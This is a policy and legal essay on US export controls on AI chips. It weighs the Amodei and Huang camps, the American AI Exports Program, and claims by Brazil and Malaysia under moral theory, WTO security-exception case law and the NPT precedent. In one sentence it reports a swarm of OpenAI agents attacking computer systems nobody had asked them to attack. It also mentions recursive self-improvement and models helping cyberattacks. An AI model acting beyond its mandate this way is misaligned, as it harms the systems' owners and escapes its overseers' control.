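Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would like to buy them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and is preparing to go public. The two sides disagree about how the United States can best stay ahead of China, and neither begins with what the country might owe others. Brazil and Malaysia come up mainly as places where chips might leak or where American firms might win customers.

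### What China might do with the chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become the main source of any country's military and economic power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. The army of a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make authoritarian repression deeper and perhaps permanent.

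When the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in January 2026, Amodei said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is strained because, unlike a warhead, an H200 has civilian uses, such as recommending videos or reading mammograms. But it explains why he rejects treating AI as a matter of trade policy. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the November rule, seems to share at least part of this view. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

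The cyber threat is less speculative than the army of geniuses. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that leading models could help attackers disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. If the United States already uses AI this way, it has good reason to expect the same of China.

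Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but he objects that Amodei skips the steps between a better model and military domination. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics or factory automation without leading in the others. To turn a better model into a drone fleet, it also needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that China is counting on this. Even if its models are a year or two behind, it could still win if it has already built them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems.

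This objection weakens the argument about drones more than the one about hacking. The chips inside a drone are usually far too weak to fall under the export controls. But a cyberattack needs little besides a capable model and enough compute to run many copies of it, and a shortage of advanced chips makes both harder to get.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Supporters of rationing focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI spread too easily. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model a little more than four months after o1's release. DeepSeek may have done so partly by training on o1's answers. Customs controls cannot stop that kind of copying, but they can be applied to chips, which are physical objects from a narrow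 supply chain.

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra made the same argument to the US Senate in December 2025, calling access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Some of the best evidence for this comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, whom Egan quotes as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

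Chip controls can only delay a given capability, though. According to Egan, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months. If a model takes 50,000 H100s to train today, then after two years, or three halvings, an equally good one would take

50,000 ÷ 2³ = 6,250.

Rationing makes most sense if the danger is China leading or drawing level at the frontier, where each new generation of models needs more compute than the last. It offers less protection against a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as one that could help design a biological weapon. Within a few years the same ability will need far fewer chips, and a country that cannot assemble 50,000 H100s may well manage 6,250.

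### Why the controls reach third countries

A control that applied only at China's border would be easy to get around. A Chinese company could buy through a broker in Singapore or rent a data centre in Johor. BIS says the November rule is meant to prevent firms from circumventing existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The affair that led to Huang's resignation made the danger look more concrete. On 23 November, BIS added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, the Singapore company involved in the affair, according to Rhodium Group.

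The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that smuggled chips and stolen research could keep China one or two years behind the United States instead of four or five. These are one blogger's guesses, but the difference is about three years, a lead that Amodei thinks would give a military the kind of advantage Marines would have over swordsmen. On this view, leaks through third countries could eliminate most of the advantage the controls are meant to give the United States.

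People who want to sell to China also have reasons to close the gaps in export controls. Rhodium Group considered two possible American policies, one in which President Trump trades access to compute for other things he wants from Beijing and one in which he tightens the controls. It concluded that either policy requires the government to deal with smuggling and unregulated renting first. The United States cannot get much from China in exchange for compute that China can get through a broker.

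### When AI helps to build AI

A lead in compute would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development, which is called recursive self-improvement. AI researchers have long used AI to write code and tune chips. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome was not inevitable, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer.

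Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, explains why this would favour whoever has the most chips. If AI systems do much of the research, a laboratory with more compute in effect has more researchers, and it can also run more experiments at once. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to taking the square root of the ratio:

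√3.5 ≈ 1.9.

Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, while Epoch AI's figures for 2025 give about 5 to 1. At Parrack's ratio, if China spent half of its one unit of compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The United States could use the surplus to run more AI workers in the economy or more cyber defenders.

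This arithmetic supports an argument for export controls that has little to do with winning a war. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, or "pace", the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects with fewer safeguards would overtake them. Chip controls would slow China too and so give American companies more time. In February 2025 Amodei had already told the newsletter ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about an AI race "aren't really opposed".

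Parrack reaches a similar conclusion but is less alarmed about losing the lead. With 3.5 times the compute, an American laboratory could match a Chinese one's research speed using under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers. This result depends on the controls working. If the national ratio fell to 3 to 1, the low end of Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 under a looser policy, the 17 to 1 surplus would shrink to (3 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 5 to 1. The United States would still have room to slow down, but with a much smaller margin for error.

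The hard part is how China responds in the meantime. Amodei's plan ends with governments coordinating across the world, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes that step as seeking Chinese cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States would therefore be asking for China's help while trying to hold it back. China might agree in exchange for relief from the controls, which the United States could offer. But Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, so a war there would cut off American chip supplies as well.

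Huang's side answers that self-improvement is another step in the ordinary development of AI. If that is right, a lead of a few years would not be decisive, and the United States would be giving up revenue and goodwill for an advantage that shrinks as China builds its own chips. But if Amodei is right, the controls need to work for only a few years to be worthwhile. Much of the dispute over China stems from this disagreement about timing, which nobody can yet settle.

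### The case for selling

Huang has argued for years that export controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. In Taipei in May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Chinese AI companies that would have kept buying Nvidia chips had to look for local ones, and Huawei gained customers it could not have won on quality.

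His point about dependence is partly about software. Programmers write most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on Huawei's chips. A company that has used Nvidia for years would have to rewrite and retest its code to move to Huawei, which gives it a strong reason to stay. Each Chinese developer who learns Huawei's system instead makes it a little easier for the next one to switch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the point about dependence more crudely in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

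David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, extends the argument to the rest of the world. In 2025 he proposed market share as the simplest test of who is winning the AI race. By that test, the United States has won if most countries run American models on American chips and lost if they run Chinese models on Huawei chips. Huawei could therefore gain market share in any country that cannot buy from Nvidia.

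A related claim is that when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, the money they would have paid it goes to Huawei, which spends some of it on designing a better chip, while Nvidia has less to spend on its own. The concern about Nvidia is weak as long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, because Nvidia can sell them what it doesn't sell to China. The January 2026 licensing rule requires sellers to certify that exports to China will not delay American orders, which assumes such a shortage. The concern about Huawei is more convincing, but Huawei can take over only as many sales as its chip supply allows.

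It is also hard to know how much of China's drive for self-reliance the controls caused. China set up its state chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and Egan puts its investment at close to $100 billion. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips by choice. Selling more H200s would not necessarily change that. But before 2022 Beijing had to persuade Chinese companies to buy inferior local chips, and since then they have done so in large part because the American controls limit their access to better ones.

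"Selling widely" can also mean selling to everyone except China, which is what Egan recommends. She wants stronger enforcement against China, the most powerful data centres kept in the United States and its closest allies, and plentiful supplies of less advanced compute for other partners. She argues that relying too heavily on restrictions alienates allies and encourages them to look for other suppliers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang, by contrast, as a "chip diplomat" who wanted to be welcome in every capital and to keep selling to China. Egan more or less accepts his argument about Brazil but rejects it about China.

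### The American AI Exports Program

The US government's main attempt to put the selling argument into practice is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It is meant to offer foreign buyers a complete set of American products, so that a ministry does not buy its chips from Nvidia and its models from a Chinese developer. According to Stan, each group of companies had to cover hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications.

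Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by July 2026, three times as many as the Commerce Department expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, spoke of "a race America has to win". Officials worried that they had too few staff for the diplomacy.

The government has since changed "AI" to "SI" in this programme's name too. The Commerce Department is also setting up what *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting the technology. The 33 packages announced on 16 November are the first that American diplomats can offer from what officials call a "menu". When a foreign customer chooses one, the US government helps the companies deal with the customer's government, speeds up export-control reviews and gives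 the companies priority for federal financing. A second phase, due to open for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the full set.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They want the government to treat it as economic statecraft, which presumably means focusing diplomatic effort where it would change a country's choice. The Salesforce package partly illustrates their worry. Stan reports that Salesforce, a business software company, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. At least some of its foreign customers therefore did not need the US government's help to find it.

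The same package also shows that buying American AI may do little for a country that wants its own compute. Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its cloud, so a government that buys them gets a service, as El Salvador did with its AI tutors, and may get no chips. Egan says openly that she hopes useful applications will reduce other countries' demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning advanced compute under their own control. A government that wants to train its own models would consider these applications a poor substitute.

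The programme does not replace rationing either. Its faster export-control review is valuable only because the United States requires a licence, so the requirement gives countries a reason to buy what the programme sells, whether or not anyone planned it. A Malaysian company that orders its own H100s now has to wait for the seller to get a licence, while a Malaysian ministry that chooses one of the programme's American packages can expect a quicker review. Governments can also negotiate their own terms, as Qatar did for the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

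### Does a case against China reach Brazil and Malaysia?

The military argument for rationing is about China. No prominent supporter of the controls suggests that Brazil will use AI-driven drones to dominate the world's democracies. The case for restricting Brazilian buyers therefore depends on whether chips or rented compute reach Chinese users through Brazil, and whether requiring licences for Brazilian buyers would stop much of that.

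For Malaysia and its neighbours there is at least public evidence of the first, since the seven organisations that BIS put on the Entity List in November were all Southeast Asian. Those listings are not evidence about Brazil, and BIS's phrase about a higher-than-normal risk of diversion gives the Brazilian government little to dispute or correct. Egan's report recommended Brazil in July 2025 as a partner to draw "closer into the U.S. orbit", and sixteen months later Brazil was on the restricted list.

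Even where chips leak, the argument supports checks on resale and on who uses the chips, but not a limit on how much compute Malaysians use themselves. The Malaysian company in Johor could show BIS its whole customer list, and its seller would still need a licence. BIS can reply that customer lists may be false and that it has few ways to verify them abroad. That is a serious reply, but in making it BIS admits that the licence requirement makes up for the limits of American inspectors more than it responds to anything the company has done.

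Supporters of rationing have another argument for restricting Brazil's access to chips, one that does not depend on diversion. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips freely. He writes of denying the supply chain for building AI to "those outside" the coalition, but a few lines later he writes of denying it to "adversaries". Brazil could be outside the coalition without being anyone's adversary, so only the first wording would cut it off for not accepting the members' standards. Amodei says that members would keep full authority over their own affairs and that he would like every country to join eventually. He also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, which a government that believes it has a right to develop AI would see as a penalty for using its sovereignty.

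The safety argument would apply to every country, including Britain and Japan, because a laboratory in São Paulo could lose control of a dangerous model as easily as one in Shanghai. It would also depend on the size of the project. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 2,000 H100s would take about 300 days to repeat the training of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. A rule against unsafe frontier training would therefore not need to stop the company in Johor from buying such a cluster, whatever the company's nationality.

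### What dependence is good for

The case for selling is less friendly to countries like Brazil than it looks, because the seller wants them to be dependent. Huang and Lutnick describe China's dependence as a benefit of selling it chips, and the BRICS leaders warned against much the same dependence.

Some of the benefit of selling widely doesn't depend on a threat to cut off supply. If a Brazilian bank buys Nvidia chips, Huawei loses a sale, American companies earn money, and Brazilian engineers learn CUDA. Sacks can count that as a victory even if Washington promises never to interfere with the bank's supplies. This kind of sale is compatible with the entitlement claim, and the non-obstruction version of that claim would require the United States to allow it.

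Rhodium Group describes those who would sell to China as betting that China's dependence "will translate into strategic leverage". That requires the United States to be able and willing to cut China off, and China to believe that it would. If the United States guaranteed the supply, it would have customers but no leverage over them. The argument that selling brings influence therefore depends on the power that the entitlement claim objects to most, one state's ability to switch off another's AI.

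How fast that power works depends on what the customer bought. An H100 in a Malaysian data centre keeps running after a dispute with Washington. Its owner would lose spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips, but the damage would be felt over several years. A government that rents compute, or relies on a model in an American data centre, could lose access the same day. Packages built around cloud services would therefore give the United States more immediate leverage than chip sales do.

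Foreign governments have also seen that the United States is willing to withdraw access to American AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. On its face, the order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. Anyone offered an American AI package might reasonably ask whether a similar order could apply to that package.

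Open talk of leverage also tends to weaken it. A government that hears officials boast of getting its developers addicted has good reason to pay for alternatives, even if they are inferior, and China is already doing so. Brazil and Malaysia cannot build their own supply chains, but they can buy from several suppliers and keep their most important systems on hardware they own. The United States would probably keep more customers if it offered binding guarantees of supply, but it would then give up leverage over them. Supporters of selling widely seldom say whether they would choose the customers or the leverage.

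### Where the views part

The entitlement view disagrees with both American camps about what states owe one another. If states must at least not obstruct one another, the United States has to justify each licence requirement to the country it affects, and a gain in Nvidia's market share would not be a justification. If states owe one another nothing, a country such as Brazil can bargain for chips but has no grounds for complaint when it fails to get them.

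The case for the controls depends on whether they work. If Chinese companies can get enough compute by buying from smugglers, renting chips abroad or making their own, the controls will not provide the time that Amodei wants for safety work, and Malaysian buyers will be burdened for nothing. Someone who believes in the entitlement claim would object to the controls even if they worked perfectly.

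Both American strategies also depend on cooperation from other governments. Amodei's coalition works only if other chipmaking countries apply the same restrictions, and Egan's partnerships work only if governments trust American suppliers enough to rely on them. Resentment of the licences among allies and would-be partners could therefore weaken either strategy, depending on how strong it is and whether those governments can act on it.

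The United States might not need a list of countries if it could reliably tell who was using a chip, and for what. It could then refuse a Chinese military laboratory without imposing special requirements on a hospital in São Paulo. If it can't, Brazil and Malaysia may stay on the list for as long as China is the target, however carefully their own companies behave.

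## Whether law or justice supports the claim

Brazil and Malaysia can treat their place on the American list as bad luck, or they can argue that the United States had no right to put them there. The BRICS leaders and the speakers in Geneva gave them little help with such an argument, because they asserted rights without deriving them from anything. Shivam Kumar, a law student in Allahabad, gets further in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), which starts from the equality of states and the right to development. Kumar treats the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule as if they had bound buyers, which they never did, but the reasoning suits the list of November 2026 at least as well. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

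1. A country needs compute in order to develop.
2. Every state, or every people, has a right to develop.
3. Whoever has a right to something also has a claim to the means it requires.
4. That claim binds the state that controls the supply.

### From a right to develop to a claim on chips

Kumar supports the first premise by pointing out that a country without powerful chips cannot train competitive models, and so cannot take part at the frontier of a technology that is changing medicine, farming and finance. But countries often develop with technology they don't make. Senegalese doctors use vaccines invented elsewhere, and they could likewise use a diagnostic model trained in California. The best reply is that a vaccine, unlike a rented model, still works after its maker has fallen out with the patient's government. That justifies having enough chips at home to run and adapt existing models,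 but it is a much weaker argument for a cluster of 50,000 H100s.

For a company, how many chips are "enough" depends on what its competitors have. 2,000 chips are little use to a company in São Paulo if its rival has 200,000. But this standard is a poor basis for a universal right, because if each country needs as many chips as the leaders have, every purchase by a leader creates a new shortage everywhere else.

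The second premise treats states and the people who live in them as the same. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by two of the people behind Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, explains why the difference matters. Thailand censors criticism of its monarchy, and Thai-made models will probably do the same. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it would function even if the country disconnected completely from the global internet. If such governments control compute, their people may be less free.

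It seems right that a people does not lose its claims because its rulers are bad, and that keeping chips from Thai hospitals would make Thais suffer twice. But the state then holds compute as a trustee for its people, and its claim is weaker when it uses that compute against them. The American rules do not draw this distinction. BIS restricted Thailand because of diversion, while the United States is a partner in a huge AI project in the United Arab Emirates, whose government has a long history of spying on human rights defenders.

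Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) gives a counterexample to the third premise. If you were dying and only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand on your brow could save you, it would be kind of him to fly in from the West Coast, but your right to life would not oblige him to. By the same reasoning, Senegal's right to develop does not oblige anyone to send it 2,000 H100s.

Now suppose that Fonda is willing to come but somebody else bars the door. That person needs a very good reason. The company in Johor is closer to this situation, since it has the money for more chips and a willing seller. In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue argued that every basic right brings a duty not to deprive people of its object, a duty to protect them from others who would, and a duty to aid them when protection fails. Thomson's example counts against the duty to aid, but not against the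 duty not to deprive. Shue thought subsistence was important enough to support all three duties, but by subsistence he meant things like food, clean water and basic health care, and few uses of an H100 are nearly that important.

The fourth premise needs a reason why the duty should fall on the United States. Robert Nozick, who believed that people owe strangers very little, still denied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that anyone may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like. He judged a researcher who invents a drug differently, because patients who can't buy it are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it. Nvidia resembles the researcher. The US government is harder to place, because it withholds American inventions and also stops Taiwanese factories from selling chips they make on Dutch machines.

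Another ground is the political theorist Arash Abizadeh's argument, in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, including foreigners. The article is about immigration, but if the argument is right, BIS owes reasons to a Malaysian firm that it threatens with penalties. Kumar asks for roughly this: a public and principled basis for any classification, a say for the affected states in choosing the criteria, and a procedure for review. Kumar admits that such a system would still sort countries, and that technologically strong countries would have the most influence over what counted as principled.

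Non-obstruction is the best supported of the three versions of the entitlement claim, though only as a presumption. A government that blocks a willing sale should have to show that the sale would endanger somebody and that a milder measure would not be enough. The United States can show this for sales to a Chinese military laboratory, but would struggle to show it for sales to a hospital in São Paulo. Equal treatment is defensible as a demand for the same procedure and standard of evidence, but not for the same number of chips. Provision reduces to a general duty of rich states to help poor ones, which they could meet just as well with power stations or vaccines as with compute.

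### Sovereign equality, development and science

Moral claims of this kind bind nobody until states accept them as law. Kumar's first legal source is Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, which bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Lawyers usually take this to mean equal legal standing. Malta and India, for example, each have one vote in the General Assembly, but neither has a claim on the other's goods.

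The International Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in 1986, when Nicaragua complained of an American trade embargo along with much graver acts. The judges held that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. They found that it did breach a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956. Brazil would therefore need to find a treaty or other specific obligation to support its claim, because sovereign equality would not be enough.

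The Declaration on the Right to Development comes close to supporting the third premise, but General Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves. It calls development an "inalienable human right" of every person and all peoples. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, and Article 4 calls international cooperation essential to providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities". The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against. In Vienna in 1993, the United States joined a consensus that reaffirmed the right, but it did not accept any duty to supply particular goods. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes the right to development binding, but only on African states, none of which controls the supply of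 chips. A draft covenant that the UN Human Rights Council sent to the General Assembly in 2023 would also bind only the states that ratified it.

The right to share in science, which UNESCO's director-general invoked in Geneva, has a firmer legal basis. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have. The argument therefore has more force against those three countries, which supply chipmaking machines and memory, than against the United States, which writes most of the export rules. Even against them, it is a weak basis for demanding a sale, because the right belongs to individuals and governments may fulfil it gradually, as their resources allow.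 The UN committee that monitors the covenant advised in 2020 that developed states should help poorer ones with science and technology, but its advice is not binding.

### Export licences in trade law

Trade law is more useful to Brazil, because the United States has accepted it and it covers export licences directly. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all World Trade Organization (WTO) members, prohibits restrictions on exports to other members, including those imposed through licences, but allows duties, taxes and other charges. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to like goods bound for every other member. Requiring a licence for exports to Brazil but not to India appears to breach both articles.

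A GATT panel set a precedent on chips in 1988. It examined how Japan policed the prices of its semiconductor exports and found breaches that included delays of up to three months in licensing chips bound for countries other than the United States. The United States has also used Article XI. In 2014 it won a case, alongside the European Union and Japan, against Chinese export quotas on rare earths.

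Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, suggests that chip controls could violate the norm against discrimination in trade. Economists call a policy "beggar-thy-neighbour" when it benefits one country at the expense of the rest. Aaronson also reports the American reply that the controls target technologies with military applications, not China's economic growth.

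That reply has a legal use under the security exception in Article XXI. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to traffic in arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". How far the exception reaches depends largely on who decides whether one of these conditions is met.

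For about seventy years no panel had to decide that question. Then Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that its own judgement settled the matter. The United States, as a third party, took a similar view. The panel rejected this argument in its 2019 report, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, which *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints at length. It reasoned that the three circumstances would not limit governments if each government could declare them present.

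A government that relies on an emergency must therefore pass several tests. The panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels are not enough. The government may then define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and it must explain them more precisely the further the situation is from war. Its measures must be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests, but the government alone judges whether they are necessary. Russia passed every test because the UN had already recognised an armed conflict with Ukraine.

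The panel drew support from the history of the clause, which the United States had drafted. An American delegate explained in 1947 that the clause needed limits so that countries could not adopt measures with "a commercial purpose" under the guise of security.

Later panels made the exception harder to use. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after it cut all ties with Qatar, but ruled that Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had nothing to do with the interest the country claimed to be protecting. In December 2022 two panels ruled against the United States. Switzerland brought one case over steel and aluminium tariffs, and the panel required a situation comparable in gravity to war and found that a global steel glut did not qualify. The other case concerned American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, and the panel required "a breakdown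 or near breakdown" in relations between states. The United States appealed both rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear them, so neither has taken effect.

A case brought by Brazil would probably be decided at the first step. American tension with China might count as an emergency by the standard of 2019, and the text does not require the emergency to involve the complaining country. By the standard of the Hong Kong panel, the tension would almost certainly not qualify, because the United States and China still trade heavily and BIS has licensed sales of H200s to China since January. The United States could argue instead that its controls concern supplies for a military establishment. No panel has interpreted that clause, and BIS would need to show a connection between chips in Brazil and the Chinese army, of which it has published no evidence.

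If the United States got past the first step, it would have a good chance with the rest, because a licence requirement is a plausible response to diversion. It would have more trouble explaining the exemption for American-owned buyers, the officials who measure success by market share, and the 25 per cent tariff that, as Kumar notes, applies to foreign-made chips on their way to China. These facts could suggest that the controls serve trade interests, and the 2019 panel's "glaring example" of bad faith was relabelling trade interests as security interests.

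### Where China's complaint stands

No one has yet tested these arguments. China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, on 12 December 2022. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports its complaint that the United States was stretching the concept of national security too far. China cited Articles I and XI of the GATT, along with rules on services, investment and intellectual property, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The page lists the case as pending, and its last entries, from February 2023, show no panel.

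The United States has always denied that the WTO can review the matter. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out at the time that the United States could also block any ruling by appealing it, and it still can. According to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, the United States has spent six years preventing appointments to the body that hears appeals.

The United States could not have blocked a WTO panel, because a panel is refused only if every member agrees. China seems to have chosen not to ask for one. A ruling would be worth little, because the United States could keep it from taking effect by appealing, and China may not want a strict reading of Article XXI while it requires licenses for its own exports of gallium and germanium. As a third party in the Russian case, China urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and referred to each member's "sole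 discretion" over its security interests. It is less restrained outside the WTO. Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports that in June a Commerce Ministry spokesperson demanded an end to "discriminatory measures against China".

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the United States asked WTO members to agree on an authoritative interpretation of the security exception, presumably one that leaves more to each government's own judgement. Adopting one takes a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the WTO's 166 members. The ministerial conference that month closed with no agreement on reform, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports no progress at a later meeting in Geneva. Brazil is unlikely to vote for such an interpretation.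 Participants told Third World Network that Brazil considers the big economies' use of the security exception far more disruptive than the special terms that developing countries get.

### Chips made outside the United States

If sovereignty gave a country such as Brazil a claim to American chips, it would give the United States an equally direct reason to refuse to export them. Kumar accepts that states have a general right to control what leaves their territory, and that international law limits this right only modestly. Brazil relies on the same right when it decides which countries may buy its weapons.

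This defence works well for a chip exported from California, but most H100s come from Taiwan, and the United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule. Its allies opposed a similar rule in 1982. That June, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment built under American licences. The European Community protested that goods and technology "do not have any nationality", and that international law offered no basis for claiming jurisdiction over people abroad because they held such items. In September a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its equipment despite the embargo, and in November Reagan lifted the restrictions.

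No international court has settled the question since. It hardly matters for Nvidia's own chips, because a state may regulate its own companies wherever they do business, and the United States could order Nvidia not to sell. It matters more for a chip that Brazilian engineers design and TSMC makes, and most of all for resale. When the Malaysian company in Johor sells 100 used H100s to another Malaysian firm, the seller, the buyer and the goods are all in Malaysia, yet the November rule requires an American licence. States may sometimes punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten their security, such as forging their currency, but applying that principle to an ordinary sale of second-hand servers would stretch it a long way.

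In practice, BIS can put pressure on a foreign company without a court's agreement. It cannot seize anything in Johor without Malaysia's permission, but it can put the company on the Entity List, which Kumar thinks would ruin most foreign firms. A state may generally choose whom its own companies deal with, so the threat is probably lawful even if the command behind it isn't. The non-obstruction version of the claim has its best legal argument here, but there is no obvious court to hear it. Taiwan, as the place of manufacture, would have a better case than Malaysia. It asked to join China's WTO consultations, citing its 26 per cent share of the world's semiconductor revenue, and USTR replied that the United States does not regard national security as open to WTO review.

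### What countries gave up for a right to nuclear energy

States have once before turned a demand for a dangerous technology into a treaty right. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it contains all three versions of the entitlement claim. It includes non-obstruction, because nothing in the treaty is to affect the right, and equal treatment, because parties hold the right "without discrimination". It also includes a mild form of provision, because parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with the needs of developing areas in mind.

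In return, countries without nuclear weapons promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire them, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material to check that none went into bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and accepted no equivalent inspection of their arsenals. Kumar calls the result a hierarchy, and many developing countries said so at the time. But they signed the treaty, which now has some 190 parties, whereas no country that buys chips ever agreed to the American list.

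The treaty did not give buyers free access to nuclear technology. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group now has 48 members, and its guidelines are not a treaty. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to supply countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. They are especially reluctant to sell plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, which can also make material for bombs. Developing countries have complained for decades that these restrictions breach Article IV. The exporters answer that a right to use nuclear energy does not entitle anyone to a particular machine from a particular seller, much as Thomson argues about Fonda. But in 2008 the group exempted India, a customer they wanted, from the inspection requirement, even though India has never joined the treaty.

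The United States attaches conditions to its nuclear exports that resemble the foreign direct product rule. A customer may need American consent to reprocess fuel that has passed through an American-supplied reactor, even if the fuel came from elsewhere. Unlike that rule, these conditions rest on an agreement that the customer's government has signed. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether in return for American nuclear cooperation. Brazil, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, enriches uranium under international inspection, but it has no comparable way to gain access to H100s by opening its data centres to inspectors.

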